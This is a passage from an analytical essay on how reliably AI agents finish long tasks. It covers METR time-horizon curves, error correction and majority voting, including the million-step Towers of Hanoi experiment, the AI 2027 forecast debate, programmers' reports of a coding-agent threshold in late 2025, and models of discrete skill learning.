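| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Growth needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2 h 35 min | 7 min | 22-fold | 18 months |
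| METR's logistic, average slope | 1 h 37 min | 2.4 min | 160-fold | 29 months |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1 h 13 min | 25 seconds | 170-fold | 30 months |

The eighteen-month figure in the opening example is therefore probably too low for METR's kind of tasks. Both fitted curves give about two and a half years, even though their 99% horizons differ.

### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

That disagreement can be even larger than in the table. Ord notes that the Weibull fit puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the logistic estimate, and that the data don't show which fit is right. Most of the information lies between 20% and 80% success, where the two curves nearly coincide.

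More runs of the same tasks would not be enough to measure a 99% time horizon. In a January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with faulty scoring in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. METR's whole collection had 228 tasks at the time. Of the 31 that lasted eight hours or more, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

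The 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon, because METR reads both off the same two-parameter curve. METR (2026) recalculated both horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which widened the gap between the two horizons.

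The gap matters because some work is worth giving to an agent only if the agent is highly reliable. METR mentions tasks that need a success rate of 98% or more, typically because mistakes are serious and hard to detect. An agent may reach the day-long threshold on a benchmark years before people can trust it to do a day of such work unsupervised.

### Mixed tasks can imitate a falling hazard

Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. In the first hour, 28% of attempts fail. Of the attempts that survive ten hours, only 7% fail in the next hour, because nearly all of them are at tasks with the longer half-life. The overall hourly failure rate falls by three quarters, even though the rate for each task stays constant.

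Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that it invalidates the inference from METR's curve, because any Weibull curve with κ below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks with constant or even rising hazards. Measuring the curve more precisely would not rule this out.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the hazard of failure changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, two successes at the one-hour task are as hard as one success at a task shorter than two hours. If it falls, the equivalent task is longer than two hours.

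Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five leading models pointed to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only attempts launched at different times. In the newer release, the same was true of three of the five models that allowed this comparison. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, the results did not point to a rising hazard for any of ten leading models.

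The test assumes that attempts are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task is a longer stretch of the same process as a short one. If difficulty grows faster than the time people need, the result would look the same as a rising hazard. To separate the two, researchers would need tasks they could cut off at several points.

The transition remains wide under either explanation, because it describes the share of all tasks of a given length that an agent completes. The success rate on a single task could change much faster. The middle estimate for the leading models in the newer data corresponds to a κ of about 1.9 within each task. If agents improve by stretching this curve uniformly, raising the success rate on one task from 10% to 90% would take only a fivefold increase in the horizon, or about nine months at one doubling every four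 months. Zhao also cites a finding consistent with this. In 83% of cases, a model either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

### Unequal steps and recovery from errors

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor always adds the same difficulty for AI. They fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. A system's horizon could therefore jump from 3 to 30 minutes with little improvement in ability, while going from 30 minutes to five hours would require much more.

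*Beyond pass@1* (2026) offers mixed evidence on whether errors at different steps of a task are independent. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 76% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long. If its errors were independent, the expected rate would be 33%. However, all ten models together averaged 51% on the longer tasks, above the 34% expected from the same calculation. Another model failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. The paper attributes such early failures to correlated errors, but errors on earlier subtasks can't explain a failure on the first one. The longer tasks may have been harder from the start.

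In other records, accuracy falls during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks could produce both patterns, since a task that causes one failure is likely to cause more. The running-total experiment is better evidence that errors cause further errors, because the researchers planted the errors themselves.

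Estimates of how long a task an agent can manage depend heavily on whether it can recover from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a model in which an error first contaminates the work and only later causes failure, unless the agent repairs it. If an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and every error is immediately fatal, it has about a 50% chance of completing a 23-step task. If an unrepaired error instead has a 5% chance per step of ruining the job, that length rises to about 44 steps, even without repair. With the same 3% error rate, a 20% chance per step of repairing the error raises it to about 130 steps, and a 50% chance raises it to about 270.

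## Error correction and tasks of unlimited length

An agent that repairs some of its errors can manage longer tasks, but in the models above there was always a length at which it would probably fail. A stronger claim is that this limit disappears once a system corrects errors faster than it makes them. A small gain in reliability could then take it from short tasks to tasks of any length. Mathematicians have proved results of this kind about computers, and the assumptions in those proofs show what would have to be true of AI for the claim to hold.

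### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a dependable computer out of parts that sometimes fail. In these lectures, published in 1956, he assumed that every part fails with the same probability ε, regardless of what the rest of the machine is doing.

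Von Neumann's simplest remedy for unreliable components is to run three copies of a circuit and add a part that outputs the majority answer. The result is wrong if most copies are wrong and the majority part works, or if most copies are right and the majority part fails. If each copy is independently wrong with probability η and the majority part fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

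Suppose the machine repeats this at every stage. If ε is below 1/6 and the copies start out right more often than not, the error rate settles at a stable level, which is 1.03% for ε = 1%, 11% for ε = 8% and 31% for ε = 15%. If ε is 1/6 or higher, the error rate eventually reaches 50%, no better than a coin toss. The stable error rate rises steeply as ε approaches 1/6 but doesn't jump. Two stable states merge into one at the threshold, as they do in the two-state equation when b falls to zero.

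The limit of 1/6 applies only under the most favourable conditions. Von Neumann's construction for arbitrary circuits needed ε below 0.73%, and it roughly tripled the number of parts with each step added to the longest chain of operations. A chain of 160 steps would multiply the parts by about 10⁷⁶. He therefore designed a second scheme, which works for ε below 1.07%. It carries each signal on a bundle of wires and repeatedly brings the wires back toward their majority value. At ε = 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in 2.7% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000-fold duplication to run for eight hours between errors, which was impractical at the time.

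Redundancy also has to continue throughout the computation. Gács (1986) points out that stored information decays, so a machine with unreliable parts must actively maintain it.

Quantum computers need error correction even more than ordinary chips do, because their basic operations fail far more often. In the late 1990s several groups proved a threshold theorem for quantum computing. If the error rate per operation is below some constant, a quantum computer can run a computation of any length, and the extra hardware and operations grow only slowly with that length. The standard versions assume that errors are independent or only weakly correlated, that many operations can run in parallel, and that fresh quantum bits are available throughout the computation.

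One proof uses error-correcting codes nested inside each other. If the threshold is 1% and the physical error rate is 0.5%, one layer reduces the error rate to 0.25%, two layers to 0.06%, and five layers to about two in a trillion. If the physical error rate is 2%, the first layer raises it to 4%.

Under both results, engineers can build a machine that will probably last through a computation of any given length. Longer computations need somewhat larger machines, and neither result describes a single machine that never fails.

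### Voting on every step

A similar method for AI is to ask a language model the same question repeatedly until one answer leads by m votes. If there are two candidate answers and each vote is independently right with probability p, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m). This is because reversing every vote in a sequence that ends with the right answer m ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer m ahead, and the reversed sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^m times as likely as the original.

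At p = 0.9, a lead of 8 leaves about one error in 43 million steps, so a million-step task fails about 2% of the time. If p is below 0.5, voting lowers accuracy. At p = 0.4, a lead of 5 reduces it from 40% to 12%.

Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so reaching a lead of m takes about m/(2p − 1) votes. The table shows the requirements for completing a million steps with a 99% chance of no errors.

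| Accuracy per vote (p) | Lead needed (m) | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 11 |
| 80% | 14 | 23 |
| 60% | 46 | 230 |
| 55% | 92 | 920 |
| 51% | 461 | 23,000 |

Near 50%, halving the distance to the threshold quadruples the number of votes needed per step. A model that improves from 49% to 51% has crossed the threshold, but it would need 23,000 votes per step, too many to be practical. A limit of 100 votes per step requires about 65% accuracy, and a limit of ten requires about 91%. Making the task longer adds far fewer votes per step. At 90% accuracy, a billion steps need a lead of only 12 votes.

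For a fixed budget, though, the length of task a model can complete rises very steeply with accuracy. With about 100 votes per step, a model can complete tasks of about 5 steps half the time at 55% accuracy, 2,300 steps at 60%, and 80 million steps at 65%.

Voting also narrows the transition for a task of fixed length. Without it, the error rate must fall by a factor of 22 for success to rise from 10% to 90%. With a lead of 3 votes, it only has to fall by a factor of 2.8, from 1.3% to 0.47% for a million-step task. If the error rate halves every four months, the transition takes six months instead of eighteen. With a lead of 8, it takes about two months.

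### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. In earlier research, leading reasoning models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, after which their success rate fell to zero. The new system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making 1,048,575 moves without an error.

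MAKER treats each move as a separate job. A language model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and replies with the next move and the new position. The software samples replies until one leads by three votes, then passes the winning position to a new call. Because the model never sees the earlier reasoning, a long record of its own mistakes cannot mislead it the way one did in the running-total experiment.

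The software also discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones.

The underlying model, GPT-4.1 mini, was small and had no special training in reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues chose it because it was cheap and its error rate was comparable to those of more advanced models. Nearly all the cost came from the first three votes on each move, after which the number of undecided moves fell exponentially.

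Splitting the task into single moves was essential. If each call had to produce many moves, two replies would count as the same vote only if every move matched, and the chance of a fully correct reply would fall exponentially with the number of moves. By the paper's formula, a model with 99% accuracy per move would cost roughly twice as much to run with 100 moves per call as with one, and over 10,000 times as much with 1,000.

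But the researchers gave the model the strategy. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it was to make the only legal move that left that disk in place. Working out the steps is often the hard part of a long project, and the model did not have to do it. A short conventional program could also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test execution separately from insight. They consider it an open question which important problems people or models can break down in this way.

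In a preliminary experiment, models split multiplication problems themselves, voting on how to divide the work and combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is a step towards automatic decomposition, although multiplication is unusually easy to divide into parts.

### Do errors have to compound?

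Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since at least 2023 that language models have a basic flaw because they write one token at a time. If each token has some chance of making the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with length, as in the p^n formula. He concluded that fixing the problem would require a major redesign.

The argument assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Critics reply that it can, by noticing the error and correcting it in later text. The running-total experiment supports them, since thinking models stayed accurate even after researchers filled the record with wrong answers.

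Self-correction can also fail. In one reply at move 539,011 of the Hanoi puzzle, the model identified a disk as free to move even though another disk lay on top of it. The model detected a problem and rechecked the position several times, but it repeated the mistake until it ran out of space. In such a case, a fresh attempt from the same position is more useful than further checking.

Correcting errors faster than they occur is not enough either. In the repair model from the previous section, even the agent with a 50% chance per step of repairing an error had a limited range, because about 9% of its errors ruined the job before it could repair them. To remove the limit, the agent must be able to reduce the chance of lasting damage to whatever level the task's length requires. Voting before each action can do this if the votes are independent and usually right, but repairing mistakes afterwards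 is not enough if some of them are irreversible.

The p^n formula may therefore describe a single unaided answer fairly well in some cases, but it doesn't limit a system that checks or repeats the model's work.

### Horizons that reach infinity

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". One of the forecast's arguments was that an AI better than people at everything should have an infinite time horizon, since it would not fall behind them at any project length. If AI can reach that level with a finite amount of capability, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

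The forecasters themselves were unsure about this argument. METR measures the share of tasks an agent completes, not whether it does better than a person. People also fail more often at longer tasks, and an AI's horizon remains finite if its success rate keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer.

They nevertheless gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 45 months in total. A horizon that starts at 15 minutes reaches 256 hours after 29 months and about 130,000 working years after 43 months, and it becomes infinite at 45 months. The forecast did not follow the curve that far, since it switched to another method once the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder.

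In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal objected that the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. Even a horizon that began at a nanosecond would become infinite in the same month. titotal accepted that such a curve might be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but found little evidence for choosing it. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's measurements. Both matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

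In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters admitted to important limitations and a few errors. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic found moved one forecaster's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters rejected most of the other criticisms and still thought faster-than-exponential growth was plausible. They argued that combining a flawed model with intuition is better than using intuition alone.

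The voting formula shows one way a horizon could become infinite at a finite level of capability. With an unlimited budget, the horizon becomes infinite as soon as accuracy on every step exceeds 50%, but with any fixed budget it stays finite until accuracy reaches 100%. This supports the possibility of very fast growth, but not a particular curve or date.

Even a truly infinite horizon might mean less than it seems to. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord considers the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability. Suppose a system's error rate starts at 1% per step and falls by 0.1 percentage points a month. Its mean run between failures is 100 steps at first, 200 after five months and 1,000 after nine. After ten months it is infinite, because the system has reached 100% reliability. Accuracy rises in a straight line throughout. If the error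 rate instead halved every few months, the mean run would grow exponentially but never become infinite.

Ord considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar to an early mathematical description of the edge of a black hole, which went to infinity only because of the coordinates it used. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's collection, however long they were. It might still be worse than people at learning from experience or at creative work, and other systems might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

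### Correlated errors and work nobody can check

All these methods work best when errors are independent, and they depend on the model's accuracy on the worst step rather than its average accuracy. If a model has the same 0.1% error rate on every step, a lead of three votes is enough to complete a million steps. But if it always fails on one step in 1,000 and never on the others, its average accuracy is still 99.9%, and voting will leave 1,000 wrong answers in a million steps.

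The Hanoi experiment came close to this problem. One move needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In two published examples of wrong replies, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move. The two replies gave different descriptions of the resulting position, so the software counted them as separate candidates, which split the votes for that move.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had tested the model twice on the same 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. But if there had been 100 steps among the million that the model would always get wrong, a sample of that size would have had a 37% chance of including none of them.

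Von Neumann called his assumption of constant, independent errors unrealistic, and warned that a machine might store a mistake and perpetuate it. He proposed shuffling the wires in each bundle to keep their errors independent. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, which could help when an error depends on the wording or on one model's training. These changes would help less with a misunderstanding that all the models share.

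Correlated errors also seem common in more realistic work, since a model usually passed either all or none of its attempts at a given METR task. Voting between complete attempts would not help with tasks the model always failed, although voting on smaller steps might.

If answers can be checked reliably, the right answer doesn't need a majority. If a model finds a valid proof in 5% of attempts and a program can verify proofs perfectly, the model will need 20 attempts on average to succeed. Voting would almost always reject that proof if the model produced one particular wrong answer much more often. But the checker must rarely accept wrong answers. At the same 5% success rate, if it accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, 16% of the answers it accepts will be wrong, and making more attempts won't reduce that share.

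Much valuable work has no checker, and taking a vote among answers may not produce a clear winner. Two sound designs for a piece of software will rarely match word for word, and the most common proposal for a research project may not be the best. It can take months to find out whether such a choice was right, and by then much other work may depend on it. If error correction removes the limit on task length, it will probably do so first in fields such as formal mathematics, where checking is easy and reliable.

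## The reported coding-agent threshold of late 2025

Programming is one of the fields where work is fairly easy to check, since a program can be run against tests. Around the end of 2025, experienced programmers began to report that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and edit software largely on their own, had crossed a threshold. They agreed on the date to within a few weeks, so their impressions can be compared with researchers' measurements from that time.

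### What the programmers reported

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led computer vision at Tesla, wrote in January 2026 that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December. He seems to have meant that they could now stay on task over a long job. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he went from about 80% manual coding and 20% agents in November to the reverse in December. He still found that the models made wrong assumptions and proceeded without checking them, and that they wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In February he wrote, more strongly, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

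Karpathy's view of agents changed less than his remark the previous October, that "they just don't work", suggests. Willison (2026), in *43 posts tagged “andrej-karpathy”*, points out that Karpathy was then describing an agent as something like an employee, able to learn on the job and use a computer, which he expected to take about a decade. His complaint about coding tools was narrower. They had been "net unhelpful" on nanochat, his 8,000-line program for training a small chatbot, because they kept mistaking its unusual code for the standard kind, though he already thought them very good at routine code. In a later interview, which Dubach summarises in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he called the tools of that period "kind of helpful".

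Nanochat does offer a rough before-and-after comparison. Earlier coding agents had failed on the project, but by March 2026 Karpathy had built a system in which an agent ran hundreds of experiments to find better ways of training nanochat. This was an easier kind of job to automate, though, because every experiment produced a score.

Simon Willison, co-creator of the web framework Django, dates the change in coding agents to November 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In a post of 4 January, Willison (2026) made a brief threshold argument, describing models that "get incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line".

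Others agreed. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “november-2025-inflection”*, quotes the writer Paul Ford, who found that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November, and Max Woolf, a former sceptic who called Opus 4.5 an order of magnitude better than coding models released months earlier. Lawson (2026), in *AI tribalism*, says he dismissed language models as amusing toys a year earlier but now has Claude Code write about 90% of his code.

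These reports are not fully independent, because programmers read one another's blogs and Willison was collecting posts that fitted his account. The programmers also dated the change mostly in hindsight. In October 2025 Willison had written that coding agents "really good at running tools in the loop" already existed. On the day Opus 4.5 came out, he published a post about how hard it had become to evaluate new models. In a May 2026 talk quoted on the blog sahilds1 (2026), he said the news from November "took a little while" to become clear. *November Inflection* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's website, describes a programmer who wrote his last lines of code by hand in late 2025 without knowing they would be his last.

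Willison has since named April 2026 as another inflection point, in a post that bubbles.town republished, because AI companies' revenue then began to reflect how useful agents had become. On 24 November 2026 he published an article called *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*. Three in a year is about one for every doubling of the time horizon, and steady exponential growth might well feel like a series of inflection points to someone who keeps trying harder jobs.

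### What the measurements show

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time were about four months. The table compares METR's figures with GPT-5's horizon extrapolated at the two faster rates.

| Model | Release | METR's 50% horizon | Projected, doubling every 89 days | Projected, doubling every four months |
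|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 8.3 hours | 6.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 14.7 hours | 10 hours |

Opus 4.5, the model most of the programmers credit, is below both projections. Opus 4.6 is between them, and it came out after Karpathy and Willison had announced the change.

The first two horizons predate a March 2026 correction that lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so they aren't quite comparable with the third. This makes little difference to the doubling time over the whole six months, which is about 104 days if the GPT-5 figure is left unchanged and about 88 days if it is reduced by the full 20%.

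METR's recalculation for Opus 4.6 showed how uncertain each estimate is. That uncertainty could easily hide a 50% jump in November, but not a tenfold one. If Woolf's "order of magnitude" referred to the time horizon, it would equal about ten months of progress at the 89-day rate, but METR's figure rose by only half between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

The benchmark scores that companies published that month are also unremarkable. Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 77.2% for Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max led by more, 58.1% to 42.8%. Under the constant-hazard formula, that gain corresponds to a 1.6-fold fall in the error rate. An 89-day doubling time would predict a 1.5-fold fall over the roughly seven weeks between the two releases.

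The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, gives a broader view. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 is 14 points a year, which predicts a rise of about 15 points over this period. The actual rise was 17. If November had brought a lasting gain of seven points, or half a year's progress, the index would have grown by only about nine points a year the rest of the time.

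None of these measures clearly departed from its recent trend in late 2025, though the trend had steepened earlier. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* calls the gains in METR's series "startlingly regular", while the same publication's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes them as faster than exponential. The doubling time has shortened since 2024, which supports the second description, but this acceleration was spread over years.

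METR's series would be less useful for checking a later report of this kind, because METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in spring 2026.

### Did people merge more code?

If agents suddenly became useful in December, programmers might have started producing much more code soon afterwards. Willison (2026), in *agentic-engineering*, reports figures from GitHub, the site where most programmers share code. Merged pull requests, which are sets of changes accepted into a project, tripled in less than a year to 220 million a month. Commits, or saved changes, more than tripled to 7.38 billion a month, but most of that increase came in the second half of 2026.

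Anthropic's record follows a similar course. Its staff and agents merged about 1,000 changes each weekday in January 2026 and about 3,000 by late May, so the number doubled roughly every three months. It then doubled about every six weeks, reaching 17,000 in early September. Willison guesses that Anthropic's newer Fable and Mythos models were a key factor, but the company also replaced its code review system during the summer, which may have altered what counts as one change.

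Neither record shows a surge at the turn of the year, although Anthropic's chart begins too late to cover November. New habits take time to spread, so usage might lag well behind a real jump in capability. The counts also measure activity rather than useful work, and an agent can split one job into dozens of commits.

### The transition in months

Under a constant hazard, the error rate must halve 4.5 times, which takes 4.5 doubling times if it halves whenever the time horizon doubles. Under METR's fitted curve, about 7.3 doubling times are needed.

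| Doubling time | Width with a constant hazard | Width on METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 13 months | 21 months |
| Four months | 18 months | 29 months |
| Seven months | 31 months | 51 months |

Even at the fastest of these rates, with a constant hazard, success on tasks of a given length never rises by more than about nine percentage points in a month, and going from 20% to 80% takes eight months. The share of work Karpathy gave to agents went from 20% to 80% in a few weeks. That share is not the same as the agents' success rate, and the difference may explain much of the sudden change he felt.

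### Why it could feel like weeks

Suppose a programmer can do a job by hand in an hour, or spend 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work. If the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the job. Delegating therefore saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than a third of the time. At the 89-day rate, an agent's success rate would rise from 30% to 36% in about three weeks, which is enough for delegating to start saving time. Lenny's Newsletter describes the November change as a move from "mostly works" to "actually works", which sounds like a similar threshold for users, but at a much higher success rate.

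A threshold explains why programmers might suddenly start delegating one kind of job, but their work includes many kinds. For the share of work they delegate to rise from 20% to 80% within a month, jobs making up three fifths of their work would have to cross the threshold in that month. With a doubling time of 89 days, the time horizon grows by only 27% in a month, so these jobs would have to be nearly equal in difficulty, and real work is surely more varied than that.

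People who try the tools only occasionally will see a larger change. Someone who tested agents properly in June and again in December would find that the horizon had grown about fourfold. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres, checked on AI tools from time to time for two years and thought them garbage, but found them astonishing when he looked again in January 2026. According to MindStudio, a software vendor, Karpathy noticed the change while on a break, when he had more time than usual. But he was already using agents for a fifth of his coding, so infrequent trials are a weaker explanation in his case.

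Switching to agents can also reinforce itself. A programmer who relies on agents gets better at directing them and arranges projects to suit them. Karpathy says his ability to write code by hand is slowly atrophying. These changes make it harder to go back, much as in a system with two stable states. A small improvement in the agents could then move a person from one way of working to the other, even if the agents improved smoothly. This seems to me the most plausible way to reconcile Karpathy's switch within a few weeks with METR's curve, though nobody has tested it.

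Better tools arrived in the same weeks. On 19 November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it described as its first model trained to work through "compaction", in which the agent condenses its record of the job when it runs out of room and continues. Previously, a job too long for the model's working memory would have failed however accurate each step was, so removing that limit could produce a real jump on long jobs. Willison noted that Claude Code already did something similar. He and *November Inflection* credit the combination of the new models and the software around them. Lawson says he has no idea whether the cause was Opus 4.5, reinforcement learning or the clever design of Claude Code.

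The models may also have made a real jump that METR's tasks don't capture, such as better judgement in large, untidy projects. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026) reports that the title of best model changed hands five times between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google around November. Several ordinary improvements within weeks of each other would feel like one large one. Separating these causes would have required running the old and new models in both the old and new tools, on the same real jobs, and the programmers' accounts include no such comparison.

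The reported jump did not extend to every kind of work. In April 2026 Karpathy observed that OpenAI's voice assistant still answered simple questions badly, while its best coding model could spend an hour restructuring an entire program. The gap was partly due to the voice assistant running on an older, weaker model. But Karpathy also pointed to training, since code can be tested automatically, while the quality of writing is much harder to score.

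## Why many separate thresholds can add up to a smooth trend

If coding agents improve abruptly in one year and voice assistants in another, a measure that covers both can rise fairly steadily. The more such abilities it covers, the smoother its rise tends to be, even if each one has a sharp threshold.

Suppose an index is the average score on 100 equally weighted tasks. AI scores zero on each task until some date, then climbs to 100% within two months. If the dates fall at even intervals over ten years, the score on a new task starts to climb about every five weeks, and each climb adds one point to the index. The index therefore rises about ten points a year, with only one or two task scores changing at any moment.

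The table shows what happens if the tasks flip more slowly or their dates lie closer together.

| Time each task takes to flip | Period over which tasks start to flip | Time for the index to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | Ten years | 8 years |
| Two years | Ten years | 8 years |
| Two months | One year | 10 months |
| Two months | All at once | 7 weeks |

Making each task flip twelve times more slowly doesn't change the width of the total transition, but bringing the threshold dates closer together shrinks it almost in proportion. Generally, the spread of the thresholds sets the width of the total transition, and the sharpness of each threshold matters only when the spread is small. The variance of the total is the variance of the threshold dates plus the variance of a single flip. In the first row, the standard deviations are 34.6 months for the dates and 0.6 months for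 a single flip, which combine to 34.6 months.

Real thresholds would be unevenly spaced. If each task's date were random, the index would gain about ten points in a typical year, give or take three. With 10,000 tasks, that variation would shrink to about 0.3 points.

A smooth index is therefore poor evidence that its components lack sharp thresholds. Finding a sharp threshold in one component also doesn't give much reason to expect the index to jump.

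The same rule applies within a single test. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that a test whose questions are all about equally hard responds only to a narrow range of capability. Varying the difficulty widens the range but makes the test noisier at each level.

### Skills learned all at once

A language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as the model grows, yet some of its abilities seem to appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain both facts in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* with a version of the averaging argument. They suppose that prediction depends on many indivisible skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful ones first.

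Suppose the j-th most common skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to j^−(1+α), where α is a positive constant, and learning it lowers the error on those predictions by a fixed amount. Once a network has learned the n most common skills, its remaining avoidable loss comes from predictions that need rarer ones. The shares of those rarer skills add up to an amount roughly proportional to n^−α, so the avoidable loss follows a smooth power law in n, even though the network learns each skill in a single step.

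If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network twice the size learns twice as many skills, and the avoidable loss falls as size^−α. If the network instead needs a fixed number of examples of each skill, learning n skills takes an amount of data proportional to n^(1+α), because the data must include enough examples of the rarest skill. The avoidable loss then falls as data^(−α/(1+α)).

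For a family of language models called Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size. At that value, doubling the number of skills removes 5.6% of the avoidable loss, and the thousandth skill alone removes less than 0.01% of what is left, which is too little to notice in the average.

To check that many sudden improvements can add up to a smooth trend, researchers trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones held an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask came up about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different points for different subtasks, while the average loss followed a power law. So the mechanism can work, but the researchers had designed the data to satisfy their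 assumptions.

The pattern was less clear in real language. When Michaud and colleagues compared seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens, the loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which they interpret as a sign that predicting most tokens requires many skills. They concede that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Some of the abrupt drops might also be noise, because they had only one training run for each size.

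They also looked for the skills themselves by grouping 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions according to which parameters mattered most for each. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell with rank roughly as the theory predicts. The measured exponent was 1.24 instead of the predicted 1.08, but the uncertainty was at least 0.2.

### What later work found

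*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also treats skills as discrete, but in its "Domino" model a network learns them one after another and spends about the same time on each, whereas in the quantization model rarer skills take longer. The Domino model predicts that loss falls equally fast with model size and with training time, which is closer to published results, according to the paper. The two models are hard to tell apart for language, though, because with an exponent of 0.083 for size, the quantization model predicts 0.077 for training time and the Domino model predicts 0.083. Both models also predict that larger networks will do no better if how often a skill is used is exactly inversely proportional to its rank, and this clearly disagrees with observation.

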